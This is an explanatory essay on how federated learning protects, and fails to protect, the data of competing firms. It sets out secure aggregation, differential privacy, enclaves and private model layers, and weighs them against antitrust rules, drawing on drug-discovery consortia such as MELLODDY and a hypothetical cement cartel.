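Most attacks on shared models start from one firm's update, the finished weights or the model's answers. Engineers can hide the updates, add noise to the weights, run the training inside secure hardware or keep part of the model on each firm's own computers. They developed most of these methods to protect phone users and patients, whose secrets are in individual records. A cement maker's secrets, such as its discount rate, are patterns across thousands of records, which some of the methods protect poorly.

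### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the participants' updates without seeing any one of them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version designed at Google for mobile phones. Suppose three firms, Ash, Beck and Cole, have updates of 5, 8 and 2 to a single weight in one round. Each pair of firms privately agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one firm adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates, so it gets the correct total of 15.

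| Firm | Value | Ash–Beck mask | Ash–Cole mask | Beck–Cole mask | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 | +4 | +1 | | 10 |
| Beck | 8 | −4 | | +7 | 11 |
| Cole | 2 | | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The server receives 10, 11 and −6, which sum to 15 because the masks cancel. In the real protocol, the firms draw masks from a very large range and use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so each message on its own looks like a random number.

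If Cole's connection fails before it sends anything, the server has 10 + 11 = 21, which still contains the masks 1 and 7 that Cole would have cancelled. Each firm therefore splits its masks into pieces in advance, and the others hold the pieces and hand them over if it drops out. But if Cole's message is only late, a server that has already rebuilt Cole's masks could remove them from −6 and recover its true value, 2. Bonawitz and colleagues prevented this by giving each firm an extra mask of its own. For each firm, the server may ask for the pieces of either the pairwise masks or the extra mask, and honest participants never supply both.

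The sum remains visible. Ash can subtract its own 5 from 15 and learn that Beck and Cole total 10. If Ash also knows that Cole's value is never above 3, Beck's must be at least 7. With only two participants, the subtraction gives the other firm's exact value. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) extends this to participants who collude with one another and with the server. The colluders know their own values, so they always learn the sum of everyone else's, and a protocol can at most hide everything beyond that sum. If Ash and Beck share their values, that sum is Cole's value alone, so Cole has no protection.

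A change of membership can expose a firm even if nobody colludes. Suppose Cole skips the next round, and Ash and Beck send nearly the same values as before. The total drops from 15 to 13, so Cole's value was about 2. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) uses a case like this to show that a protocol can be secure in every round and still leak over several. Training in pairs can also expose the firms' values. Ash and Beck total 13, Beck and Cole total 10, and Ash and Cole total 7. These add up to 30, which counts every firm twice, so the total for all three is 15. Subtracting each pair's total from 15 gives 2 for Cole, 5 for Ash and 8 for Beck.

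These sums are exact only if the updates stay the same between rounds, which is roughly true near the end of training. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes an attack with weaker requirements. The observer sees only the joint model after each round and knows who took part. It solves for a few features of each firm's update that show whether a particular record was in that firm's data, rather than rebuilding the whole update. The observer never interferes with training, so nobody can detect the attack.

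The remedy from So and colleagues is to put participants in fixed groups that train together or not at all. Three cement makers would have to skip every round in which one of them is missing.

Secure aggregation also makes false reports harder to detect, because the server receives only the total of the updates. When Cole reported 10 tonnes for a new house instead of 15, a server with access to each update could have detected that Cole's was out of line. Kerkouche and colleagues could still identify participants who were sabotaging the model, but they did so by undoing some of the protection.

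### Noise that hides a record

Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the finished model reveals, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out. Differential privacy does. A training procedure $M$ that includes random noise is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results $A$ and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit, such as one delivery. The smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is, the less that unit can affect what comes out. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0$, no result can be more than 0.1% likelier because of one delivery. In practice, the firm caps how far any single record can move the weights, then adds enough noise to cover a movement of that size.

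A differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, calls the guarantee event-level privacy when that unit is a single transaction. This would suit a builder who wants to keep one purchase secret, but not Cole.

Suppose Ash wants to know whether Cole's 10,000 records come from housebuilders or from road contractors, and thinks both equally likely. Replacing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{0.001}$, so replacing all 10,000 can change it by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The guarantee therefore allows Ash to reach odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer. If the question is whether Cole discounts 20% or 50% of its sales, only 3,000 records differ, and the limit is about 20 to 1. *ULDP-FL*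 (2023) lists this extension from one record to many as group differential privacy.

These are upper limits on what Ash could learn, and a real attack may achieve far less. But noise on individual records can leave a firm's averages almost unchanged. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) gives the example of adding random noise, centred on zero, to every record. If Cole adds noise of about £10 to each of 10,000 prices, nobody can tell what one customer paid, but the average of the noisy prices is off by only about 10p (£10 ÷ √10,000). *QuanText* reports that research on property inference has likewise found that differential privacy protects dataset-wide statistics only weakly.

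Even weak differential privacy can help against attacks on single records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tested a federated model on genetic data. At $\varepsilon = 200$, which provides no useful formal guarantee, the attack's accuracy still fell to 38%, about 28% below its score against the unprotected model, while the model stayed 83–85% accurate in most settings. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the attack did little better than guessing.

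Protecting records can also have little effect on how well a model ranks patients by risk. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), five hospital units trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Protecting each record lowered the chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived from 0.898 to 0.896. But F1, a score that combines the share of deaths the model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, fell by 22%, and training took about four times as long.

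### Noise that hides a whole firm

Cole needs a guarantee that covers the whole firm. $D$ and $D'$ then differ in one firm's entire participation, and the noise has to mask everything that firm contributed. Suppose the firms cap each update to the weight for a new house at 5 tonnes in either direction, and the server adds noise of about 5 tonnes to the sum. When the sum is averaged over three firms, the noise leaves an error of about 1.7 tonnes on a house that needs 18, compared with 0.05 tonnes when it is averaged over 100 firms. The server adds fresh noise in every round.

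Small groups also lack a protection that phone networks have, according to *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022). A phone network trains on a random sample of phones each round, so an observer can't be sure that any particular phone took part. Companies in a small consortium normally take part in every round, so they don't get the added protection of this uncertainty.

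With three firms, the formula limits how useful a strongly protected model can be. If each firm has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with $\delta = 0$, removing all three firms, one at a time, changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{0.3}$, or 1.35. If training on all their data produces an accurate model 90% of the time, the same procedure must produce one at least 67% of the time with no data at all (0.9 ÷ 1.35). That is possible only if the firms hardly needed the data. With 96 participants, the factors multiply to about 15,000, so the formula no longer rules out a useful model.

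Recent experiments show the same difference between small and large groups.

| Test | Participants | Protected unit | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths (F1) | 5 | Record | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Radar signals (macro-F1) | 5 | Participant | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Sonar signals (macro-F1) | 5 | Participant | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Images (accuracy) | 96 | Participant | 0.972 | 0.829 |
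| News articles (accuracy) | 96 | Participant | 0.938 | 0.758 |

The radar and sonar results come from *Fed-IGTD* (2026) at its tightest settings. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the categories. The two datasets have only 351 and 208 records, so the losses are probably larger than a cement maker would see. The loss was smaller on a dataset of 1,000 loan records.

Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, ran the tests with 96 participants at $\varepsilon = 0.99$. Each task had two categories, so guessing would have scored about 0.5. The participants trained only a small last layer on top of an existing model, because a whole network trained from scratch did no better than chance. At $\varepsilon$ of about 10, the small layer nearly matched its unprotected accuracy. The participants were divided into six groups of 16, and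 the guarantee assumed an observer who saw only each group's total, so the noise from all 16 protected each participant. Participants who colluded could subtract their own noise along with their own updates. In a three-firm version of this design, Ash could subtract its own noise, leaving Cole protected only by Beck's noise and its own.

How much performance a privacy guarantee takes away also depends on the model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. With a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 3$, the score of a model with about 1 billion weights fell from 0.795 to 0.462, while that of a model with about 2 billion fell only from 0.872 to 0.789. Loosening the guarantee to $\varepsilon = 8$ recovered very little of the loss.

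More data per participant reduces the accuracy lost to participant-level noise, according to *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026). Unfortunately for a consortium, the firms with the most data also need a shared model least.

### Sealed hardware and private layers

The three cement makers could avoid noise by sending their records to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a computer that nobody can look inside. The enclave encrypts its memory with keys the rest of the machine never holds. Before sending anything, each firm checks an attestation, a signed measurement of the software the enclave has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to the graphics processors that train models, covering both the data and the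 weights while they are in use.

An enclave could pool the raw records, test them for errors and return only forecasts. It could also run code that rejects any record less than 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor could confirm from the attestation that this code was running. But the attestation wouldn't show whether Beck had entered the true dates.

Who houses the machine still matters, and it would be unwise to let Ash do it. Newer enclaves give up resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). In these designs, identical data produce identical encrypted text, which an attacker with a device on the memory connection can exploit. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes a rollback attack, in which the operator resets an enclave's stored data to an earlier state, and says that existing enclave-based systems for federated learning ignore the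 problem. An operator who could rewind a round and rerun it without Cole could work out Cole's value from the two totals.

Firms can also share only part of a model. The shared layers turn each record into a list of numbers, and each firm trains its own final layers to turn those numbers into a prediction. It never shares these final layers. A drug company could learn general chemistry from the group this way while keeping the layers for its own experiments private.

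Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, found that the shared layers can still reveal whether a particular task was part of the training. The attacker feeds examples of the task into these layers and checks how closely related the resulting lists of numbers are, without needing imitation models or access to the final layers. The attack was stronger with the actual training examples but also worked with fresh examples of the same kind, which a rival drug company might well have. Private layers would therefore not reliably hide which tasks a competitor had contributed.

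### Beside the antitrust safeguards

Each of these methods resembles a defence that companies have offered in information-exchange cases, and often has the same weakness.

| Technical method | Antitrust counterpart | Shared weakness | What the technical version adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Totals and averages | Rivals can subtract their own figures or compare totals after a firm leaves | The operator doesn't see separate figures either |
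| Differential privacy | Anonymity | Hides a single sale better than a firm's habits | A limit that holds whatever else the rival knows |
| Training only on old data | Time lags | A pricing rule can outlast the prices | Nothing by itself |
| Server or enclave | Intermediary | Rivals still receive whatever comes out | With an enclave, proof of which software ran |

Of these methods, differential privacy improves most on its counterpart, the anonymity of reports like Agri Stats'. Lists of participants undid that anonymity, but a differential privacy guarantee covering a whole firm would still hold against a rival with such a list.

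Secure aggregation has no equivalent of the 1996 safety zone's minimum number of contributors or its cap on each one's share. The masks still cancel if Ash supplies 90% of the total, so a consortium would have to write such limits into its software separately.

Federated learning makes time lags harder to enforce. An intermediary running a central pool can delete recent records, but in federated learning each firm keeps its own records. Nobody else can see whether Beck has left out last month's sales, so the members have to trust one another or hire an auditor.

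Companies may end up relying on contracts as much as on mathematical protections. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. Research in the field concentrates on technical problems such as the bandwidth needed to send updates, while the interviewees worried more about trust, privacy law and persuading partners to join.

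### Rivals who follow the same advice

All these methods are meant to stop one firm from learning another's secrets, but none was designed to stop rivals from acting on the same advice. Suppose the cement makers use secure aggregation inside an enclave, add enough noise to hide every firm's data, and somehow still get a good forecast. If each firm keeps to its usual market share, the forecast works as a table of quotas.

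Differential privacy deliberately allows people to learn overall patterns about a population. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) explains that preventing this would rule out most scientific research. A hospital, for example, wants to learn that a drug works without learning who took it. But overall patterns may be the information rival sellers find useful. Next month's total demand, or the share of customers who leave after a 5% price rise, can help them coordinate without revealing anything about a particular firm.

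Secure aggregation could even help a cartel track its sales. Awaya and Krishna showed that knowing total sales can be enough to sustain collusion in some markets, and secure aggregation computes totals. The citric acid cartel paid Swiss auditors to check its members' sales. Members of a modern cartel could compute their total without showing their records to an auditor, but then nobody would check whether they had reported their sales truthfully.

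Better protection may also draw more rivals into one project. A large firm that stays out for fear of exposing its customers might join once encryption removes that fear, and more of the market would then use the same model. The rent study's results for Lease Rent Options suggest that a common tool can matter even when it uses relatively little confidential data.

Private final layers are a partial exception. If each cement maker trains its own last layer on its own deliveries, the forecasts will differ, much as the rents from RealPage's models vary with each building's own data. The difference could be small, because the makers share every layer below the last. The RealPage judgment addresses the problem more directly by barring the company from using one synthetic curve for competing owners in the same area. Encryption cannot replace this kind of rule about who may use which model.

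### Could a model that reveals nothing help competition?

A consortium can reply that following the same good advice isn't necessarily harmful. If a model leaks no secrets and saves its members money, they may compete harder. Small firms may also win customers from the market leader with a tool they could not have built alone. Some economic models support this, including Kirby's finding that buyers gain when firms that choose output share demand information. But those models assume that the firms don't collude. If a shared forecast cuts the cost of cement by £2 a tonne, buyers gain at most about £2 under competition. If it also helps the firms keep prices £5 higher than they would otherwise be, buyers lose at least £3.

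The reply is most convincing for models that improve a product and have little to do with its price, such as fraud detectors, and least convincing for tools that recommend prices.

The consortium also has to show that the shared model is better than what each firm could train alone, which strong protection makes harder. Federated training lowers performance even before anyone adds noise. In the hospital benchmark, the best federated method scored 0.897 at ranking patients by risk, against 0.929 for a model trained on all the records in one place. With three firms, noise strong enough to hide each of them could wipe out the rest of the gain over training alone. An agency should therefore ask for the privacy guarantee and the accuracy of the same version of the model, so that a consortium doesn't report accuracy without noise and privacy with it.

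If the model really reveals nothing about its members, they also have no confidentiality reason to keep it from others. Ash, Beck and Cole could sell the forecast to builders, who could use it to bargain, and to a company thinking of opening a fourth cement works. A fair price would answer any objection that outsiders hadn't paid for the training. Wider access wouldn't remove the risk of coordination, as the Danish concrete prices showed, but it would at least give buyers the same information as the sellers.

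## Training consortia and the rules for joint projects

Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, trained a shared model in a project called MELLODDY. Several of them have since joined other training projects with competitors. The companies and their contractors have published a lot about how they keep their data secret, but little about competition law. Under that law, they may have to show that they needed to cooperate at all and that they shared no more than the project required.

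### MELLODDY's shared trunk and private heads

The MELLODDY model predicts how a chemical compound will perform in a laboratory test, or assay. One assay might measure how strongly the compound blocks a particular protein, and another whether it damages liver cells. Each company had decades of results, most of them unpatented, and treated them as trade secrets. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) report in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* that the main training data covered about 100 million measurements of some 20 million compounds in more than 40,000 assays.

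The companies wanted to keep their assays private, so they jointly trained only the model's lower layers (the trunk), and each kept its own final layers (the head). Each company also removed the names of its assays and target proteins from the training files, so each assay appeared on the platform only as a column number.

Owkin, a French AI company, ran the server that combined the updates to the trunk, and each drug company kept its data in its own cloud account. The companies used secure aggregation with an extra mask known only to the ten of them, so Owkin couldn't read even the sum of their updates.

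The companies had good reason to hide their updates. In tests, an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a particular compound was in that company's data. An attacker who sees only the total of the updates can still learn that some member tested the compound, but not which one. That protection would fail if a company missed a round, so all ten had to stay connected throughout. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. They also concluded that differential privacy would have reduced accuracy too much.

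An outside security firm audited the platform. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every change to the code before it took effect. The project's risk analysis covered members who might snoop but not members who might falsify their data, on the reasoning that a company that did so would damage its own model more than the others'. That reasoning fails when the company can correct for its own false data, as Cole could with its copy of the cement forecast.

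The joint model performed slightly better than the companies' own models. It typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% of the gap at estimating how active they were. The companies' own models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1 on the sorting task and 0.3 to 0.4 on the estimates, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. A company that scored 0.70 on sorting would therefore have reached about 0.712, and one that scored 0.35 on the estimates about 0.363. The joint model could also make confident predictions about a range of compounds roughly 10% wider. It helped most with predicting toxicity and how the body absorbs and clears a drug.

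All ten companies gained, though not equally. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) that companies that contributed a lot of data "didn't get much out", while those that contributed little got more. Meng and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. The big contributors may have accepted this because a rival with slightly better toxicity forecasts would take few of their customers. The European Union also helped fund the project.

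### Protein structures, antibodies and a rival as host

Nine drug companies now belong to a network, run by the software company Apheris, that trains models on the shapes of proteins. Five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) completed its first project, fine-tuning OpenFold3, an open model from an academic group at Columbia University, to predict how a drug molecule sits in its target protein. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports more than 20,000 structures in the private data. Of the 240,000 structures in the main public archive, only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug.

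The five companies kept their structures in-house and sent an update after every ten training steps. The finished model placed the drug molecule accurately in 10 percentage points more of the test cases than the best public model did. It also beat every model that one company had fine-tuned alone, but Apheris' summary doesn't give the size of that lead. That figure matters more in competition law. Any of the five could have fine-tuned OpenFold3 on its own structures without talking to a rival, so the benefit of cooperating is the improvement over a model fine-tuned alone.

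Apheris, which sells the technology, reports that it tests models with simulated attacks before release, but its summary gives no attack scores. Its *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how a company that wasn't ready when a training cycle began joined the next one, which kept the project on schedule. This practice may weaken the protection, because latecomers are the easiest members to study.

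The project also required a lot of contact between competitors. Specialists from each company worked on a common data format and quality thresholds, and resolved unusual cases in technical discussions. Discussing protein structures is much safer than discussing a kiln shutdown that will last until September, but the same specialists may know which diseases their employer plans to work on next.

Another consortium, FAITE, uses federated learning to predict properties of antibodies and other biological drugs, such as viscosity and heat resistance, and its members are AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and UCB (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker acted as an independent broker between them, according to its *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026). The firm asked each company about its data and aims, then gave the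 group anonymised analyses that helped it design the training.

FAITE's arrangement lets the members plan the project without questioning one another, which addresses a risk that encryption does not. It works less well if only one of the five members has a certain kind of antibody, since the others may guess whose data an "anonymous" line describes.

AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson belong to both FAITE and the OpenFold3 group. They are also working with AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb on a model of how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. An agency that looked at one consortium at a time would miss how often the same companies meet.

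Eli Lilly's TuneLab has no neutral host. Other companies may use some of Lilly's models in return for letting Lilly train the models on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had admitted about 50 by April 2026, according to Amsen. Lilly interviews applicants to judge the quality of their science. TuneLab's users depend on a drug company that may compete with them. MELLODDY's server operator did not sell drugs, and members still hid even the combined updates from it.

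| Project | Members | Who stood between them | Published gain over training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | Owkin, which could not read the updates | 4% and 2% of the remaining gap |
| OpenFold3 project | Five drug companies | Apheris | Better than every single-company model, margin not in the summary |
| FAITE | Five drug companies | A law firm, for planning | None in the firm's summary |
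| TuneLab | Lilly and about 50 others | Nobody, since Lilly is the host | None in Amsen's article |

None of these accounts mentions a review by a competition authority or describes any safeguard as an antitrust measure. Some of the confidentiality rules would also work as antitrust safeguards, because a company that cannot see its rivals' assays cannot use them to plan around its rivals' research.

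Pooling helps more when the members' data differ. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a test in which American national laboratories fine-tuned a language model on four supercomputers, each with a different set of chemistry tasks. Over eight rounds, the joint model's error fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the joint model did better than any site's own model. The researchers had divided the tasks by type, so a site that had seen only reactions was bound to struggle with molecular properties. The laboratories aren't commercial rivals, but among companies that are, such specialisation would increase both the benefit and the danger, because if only one company works on a subject, everything the model learns about it comes from that company.

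### Whether the companies need to share

Under the American rule of reason, a plaintiff first has to show that a joint project harms competition. The firms then have to show its benefits. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved those benefits with less harm. American Airlines and JetBlue lost under this test when they defended an alliance on routes in the north-eastern United States. The alliance had reduced the number of flights, and the International Center for Law & Economics notes that the airlines had no reliable evidence for the efficiencies they claimed and could have achieved them by less restrictive means.

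European law puts more of the burden of proof on the companies. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if they can prove that it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves real competition in the market.

A training consortium can measure necessity more precisely than an airline can, because it can retrain its model without some of the data and see how much worse the model performs. The cement makers could run this test.

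1. Ash, Beck and Cole each train a forecast on their own deliveries and public statistics, and test it on months they held back.
2. They train the shared model and test it on the same months.
3. They remove one kind of information at a time, such as prices or customer names, and train again.
4. They repeat the exercise with older data and with stronger privacy protection.

Suppose Cole's own forecast is off by 12% on average, and the shared one by 7.8%. Removing prices from the shared data raises the error to 8%, and also removing records less than a year old raises it to 8.3%. The makers then have a good case for sharing old tonnages, which give them most of the improvement, but almost no case for sharing prices, which improve the forecast by 0.2 percentage points and would help them coordinate.

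The test would also reveal projects that shouldn't exist. If Ash's own forecast is off by only 8%, Ash gains next to nothing from a shared forecast that is off by 8.3%, and an investigator might ask why it joined.

### Data pools and the companies left out

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, participants in a data pool should in principle see only their own information and the final, aggregated information of the others, and whoever manages the pool should collect only what its legitimate purpose requires. Federated learning with secure aggregation comes close to that design. But a pool of three could follow the guidance fully and still leak information if a participant subtracts its own contribution from the total.

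A pool can also harm competition by keeping companies out. Irish insurers shared claims records through a database called Insurance Link to help detect fraud. The Commission objected that Insurance Ireland, the trade association that ran it, had made it hard for some insurers to get access, which put them at a disadvantage in motor insurance. In 2022 the association made binding commitments to open the database to non-member insurers on fair terms. Banks that trained a fraud detector together would face the same issue if a new bank couldn't join.

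The protein-structure network may face it too. *Nature* reported, in a passage reprinted in Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold*, that there were no plans to offer the consortium's model to non-members. Apheris confirms that the weights belong to the participating companies. Amsen wrote that the training would improve the public tool for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with those terms. A biotech start-up can still use the public version of OpenFold3, but the consortium's model outperformed it by 10 points.

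Widening access to a shared model isn't always the right remedy. For a drug model, it mainly creates a privacy problem, because more companies could try to extract training data from the weights. For a rent-setting tool, it would worsen the competition problem, because a tool that every landlord uses can align rents across a whole city. ICLE's proposed safe harbour for pooled training data would require access on equal terms for all market participants. That suits drug models and fraud detectors, but it would remove one of the few natural limits on a pricing tool.

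### Legal protection for joint research

Under a European regulation in force since July 2023, competitors may run joint research projects without a case-by-case assessment if their combined market share is no more than 25%. If their share rises above 25% because the project succeeds, they keep this exemption for two more years. Ten of the world's largest drug companies could easily exceed 25% together in the market for treating some disease, and would then have to assess the agreement themselves.

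The regulation also requires that all parties get full access to the results, which for a training consortium probably means the model's weights. The rule is meant to let partners keep competing, using what they have discovered, but it pushes consortia to give every member the file that is easiest to attack. A hosted service that only answers queries would leak less information, but it would comply less clearly with the rule.

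In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures a smaller advantage. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government owes a successful plaintiff only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The Department of Justice published one such notification, dated October 2025, from a drug manufacturing consortium. The Act has its own necessity test, as it does not protect exchanges of price, cost or sales data that the venture doesn't reasonably require.

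### What the United States withdrew in 2024

From 2000 to 2024, American companies could also consult guidelines from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on collaboration between competitors. The agencies would normally not challenge a project if its members together had no more than 20% of each market it affected. Three firms with 6% each would qualify, but the cement makers' combined share would be far above the limit. A research venture also qualified if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar research. Neither protection covered price fixing or other conduct that is illegal per se.

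The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 without replacing them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* lists their four reasons:

- The guidelines did not reflect decades of later court decisions.
- They relied on policy statements the agencies had already withdrawn, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes.
- Their analytical methods were out of date.
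- They did not address newer developments such as AI and algorithmic pricing.

Two FTC commissioners objected. Melissa Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, argued that the agency should use guidance to tell the public where it stands.

On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into what new guidance should contain, and asked specifically about algorithmic pricing and data sharing. Respondents disagree about whether companies need more freedom to pool data or clearer limits on it.

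### Restoring the safe harbours

ICLE, which wants the 20% threshold restored and a 25% threshold for research, argues that most of the damage from uncertainty is invisible because it occurs in projects that companies shrink, postpone or never start when a lawyer can't tell them what the law allows. It gives examples from AI developers, who want clearer rules for safety work. But several of the drug projects began after the guidelines were withdrawn. Five companies announced the OpenFold3 project in October 2025, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported, and Lilly opened TuneLab the same year. Uncertainty evidently didn't stop these large companies, which have large legal departments, but their projects don't refute ICLE's argument because nobody can count the abandoned ones.

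For pooled data, including data for training AI, ICLE proposes to presume that an arrangement is lawful, whatever the members' market share, if it meets four conditions:

1. An independent third party administers it.
2. The members share only aggregated or anonymised data.
3. They exclude current prices, output, capacity and business plans.
4. Market participants can get access on equal terms.

The cement makers could meet all four conditions by hiring an outside company, training on year-old deliveries, and selling the forecast to any producer that asked. They would then have a presumption of legality with nearly 100% of the market, and their forecast could still serve as a table of quotas. ICLE warns that a jointly trained and jointly deployed model could become a means of coordination once firms start to use it, but none of its four conditions covers that use.

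On pricing software, ICLE wants the agencies to adopt the distinction it finds in the RealPage judgment between rivals' non-public data and all other data. That matches the judgment's rule for software in use. For training, the judgment also allows some of rivals' non-public data once it is a year old. A guideline that copied only ICLE's summary would therefore not address which data may be used for training, the question most relevant to a shared model.

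The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, would restore the withdrawn health-care safety zone, extend it to every industry, and then add tiers. Companies could share aggregated, anonymised or old data more freely, while exchanges with a higher risk of coordination would get closer scrutiny. ITIF considers information sharing between competitors overwhelmingly beneficial, and thinks the savings from clear rules would far outweigh the harm from the few bad exchanges the rules would miss. It doesn't address Mekki's objection, which concerns the same kinds of data that ITIF would let companies share more freely.

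ITIF's ideas on pricing tools are more useful for shared models. It argues that a safe harbour should depend on signs that each firm decides for itself, including that the tool doesn't draw on rivals' sensitive data, optimise for the firms jointly, or hinder a firm that wants to depart from its advice. ITIF also suggests that the FTC use its separate power over unfair methods of competition against firms that make collusion easier without any agreement. That power might reach a common forecast that the Sherman Act can't, although the courts require some sign of bad intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

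### Rules for what may train a model

The American Action Forum, a think tank, also wants to avoid excessive rules, but its *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* recommends that the agencies clarify what information firms may use to train a common pricing model, how old that information must be, and how much freedom each firm must keep to set its own price. For information exchanges, it suggests a minimum number of contributors, a maximum share for each, or both. It also recommends rules on what the intermediary may do with the raw data for its own business. The lack of such rules matters for companies like Apheris and Owkin, which might use what they learn from one consortium to sell services to the next.

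*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, asks the agencies to protect the people whose records companies combine. Its main remedy is data minimisation, which lets a business collect, use and transfer personal data only as reasonably needed to provide what the customer asked for. EPIC also wants limits on the use of personal data to set individual prices. Minimisation resembles the necessity test, but it protects privacy rather than competition. Three landlords could delete every tenant's name and income, pool last night's rents, and train a model on them that could still raise what those tenants pay.

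EPIC criticises a court order that required Google to apply "appropriate privacy-enhancing techniques" before sharing data with rivals but didn't specify which ones. Any consortium agreement that promises "privacy-preserving" training has the same flaw unless it names the method, the unit it protects and the strength of the guarantee.

The strictest option is to ban the pooling of competitively sensitive data. New York's rental law and the Greystar judgment come close to such a ban for rent-setting software. A ban is easy to understand, and an investigator wouldn't have to prove how much of the data a model retains or whether an old price still reveals a pricing rule. A limit on the data's age is harder to enforce, especially in federated learning.

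The effect of a ban on pooling sensitive data depends on what counts as sensitive. MELLODDY's members regarded their assay results as trade secrets, so a ban on pooling anything confidential would have ended that project. A ban limited to prices, costs, output and plans would have allowed it, but would stop the cement makers from sharing even old tonnages, including for a forecast that cut waste.

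| Proposal | Drug-discovery model | Cement forecast | Tool trained on current rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLE's four conditions | Protected only if outsiders get access | Protected, if run independently on old data | Not protected |
| ITIF's baseline, the old health-care zone | A separate research rule would probably protect it | Not protected, with three contributors and two above 25% | Not protected |
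| American Action Forum's clarifications | Little concern, since the data aren't commercial | Depends on the time lag and the minimum number of contributors | The main target |
| Ban on pooling prices, costs, output and plans | Allowed | Illegal | Illegal |

### The test applied to a drug model and a pricing model

MELLODDY's members would have a good case that training together was necessary. They wanted to better predict which compounds work and which are toxic, and they could show that each company's own model did worse, though only slightly. They shared no prices or sales figures. Each company also kept the most revealing part of its model private, which is good evidence that they had looked for a less risky design.

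An investigator could suggest that the companies create new data for everyone instead. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that this might be better than more complex federated learning. His company has joined Ligand-AI, led by Pfizer and a research charity, which is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and will publish the results. OpenBind, a British project, hopes eventually to publish half a million structures with other facilities. Anyone could use these public data, and they would not reveal companies' secrets. But they will take years to produce and won't include the results that companies already hold.

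Companies can also share more openly where they compete less. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that companies in a European project called eTRANSAFE shared drug-safety information from over 10,000 studies. MELLODDY's largest gains were in a similar area, so a consortium limited to toxicity would have kept much of the benefit and revealed less about its members' research plans.

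The harm to price competition is remote. Aled Edwards, who heads the research charity behind Ligand-AI, told Amsen that inventing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years and that AI might cut the first year to six months. Harm to research competition is a more realistic concern. If four companies rank their candidate drugs with the same binding model, they may all drop the same ones, and patients would lose a medicine that one of the four might have pursued on its own. This is another form of the risk of common advice, and no privacy method would reduce it.

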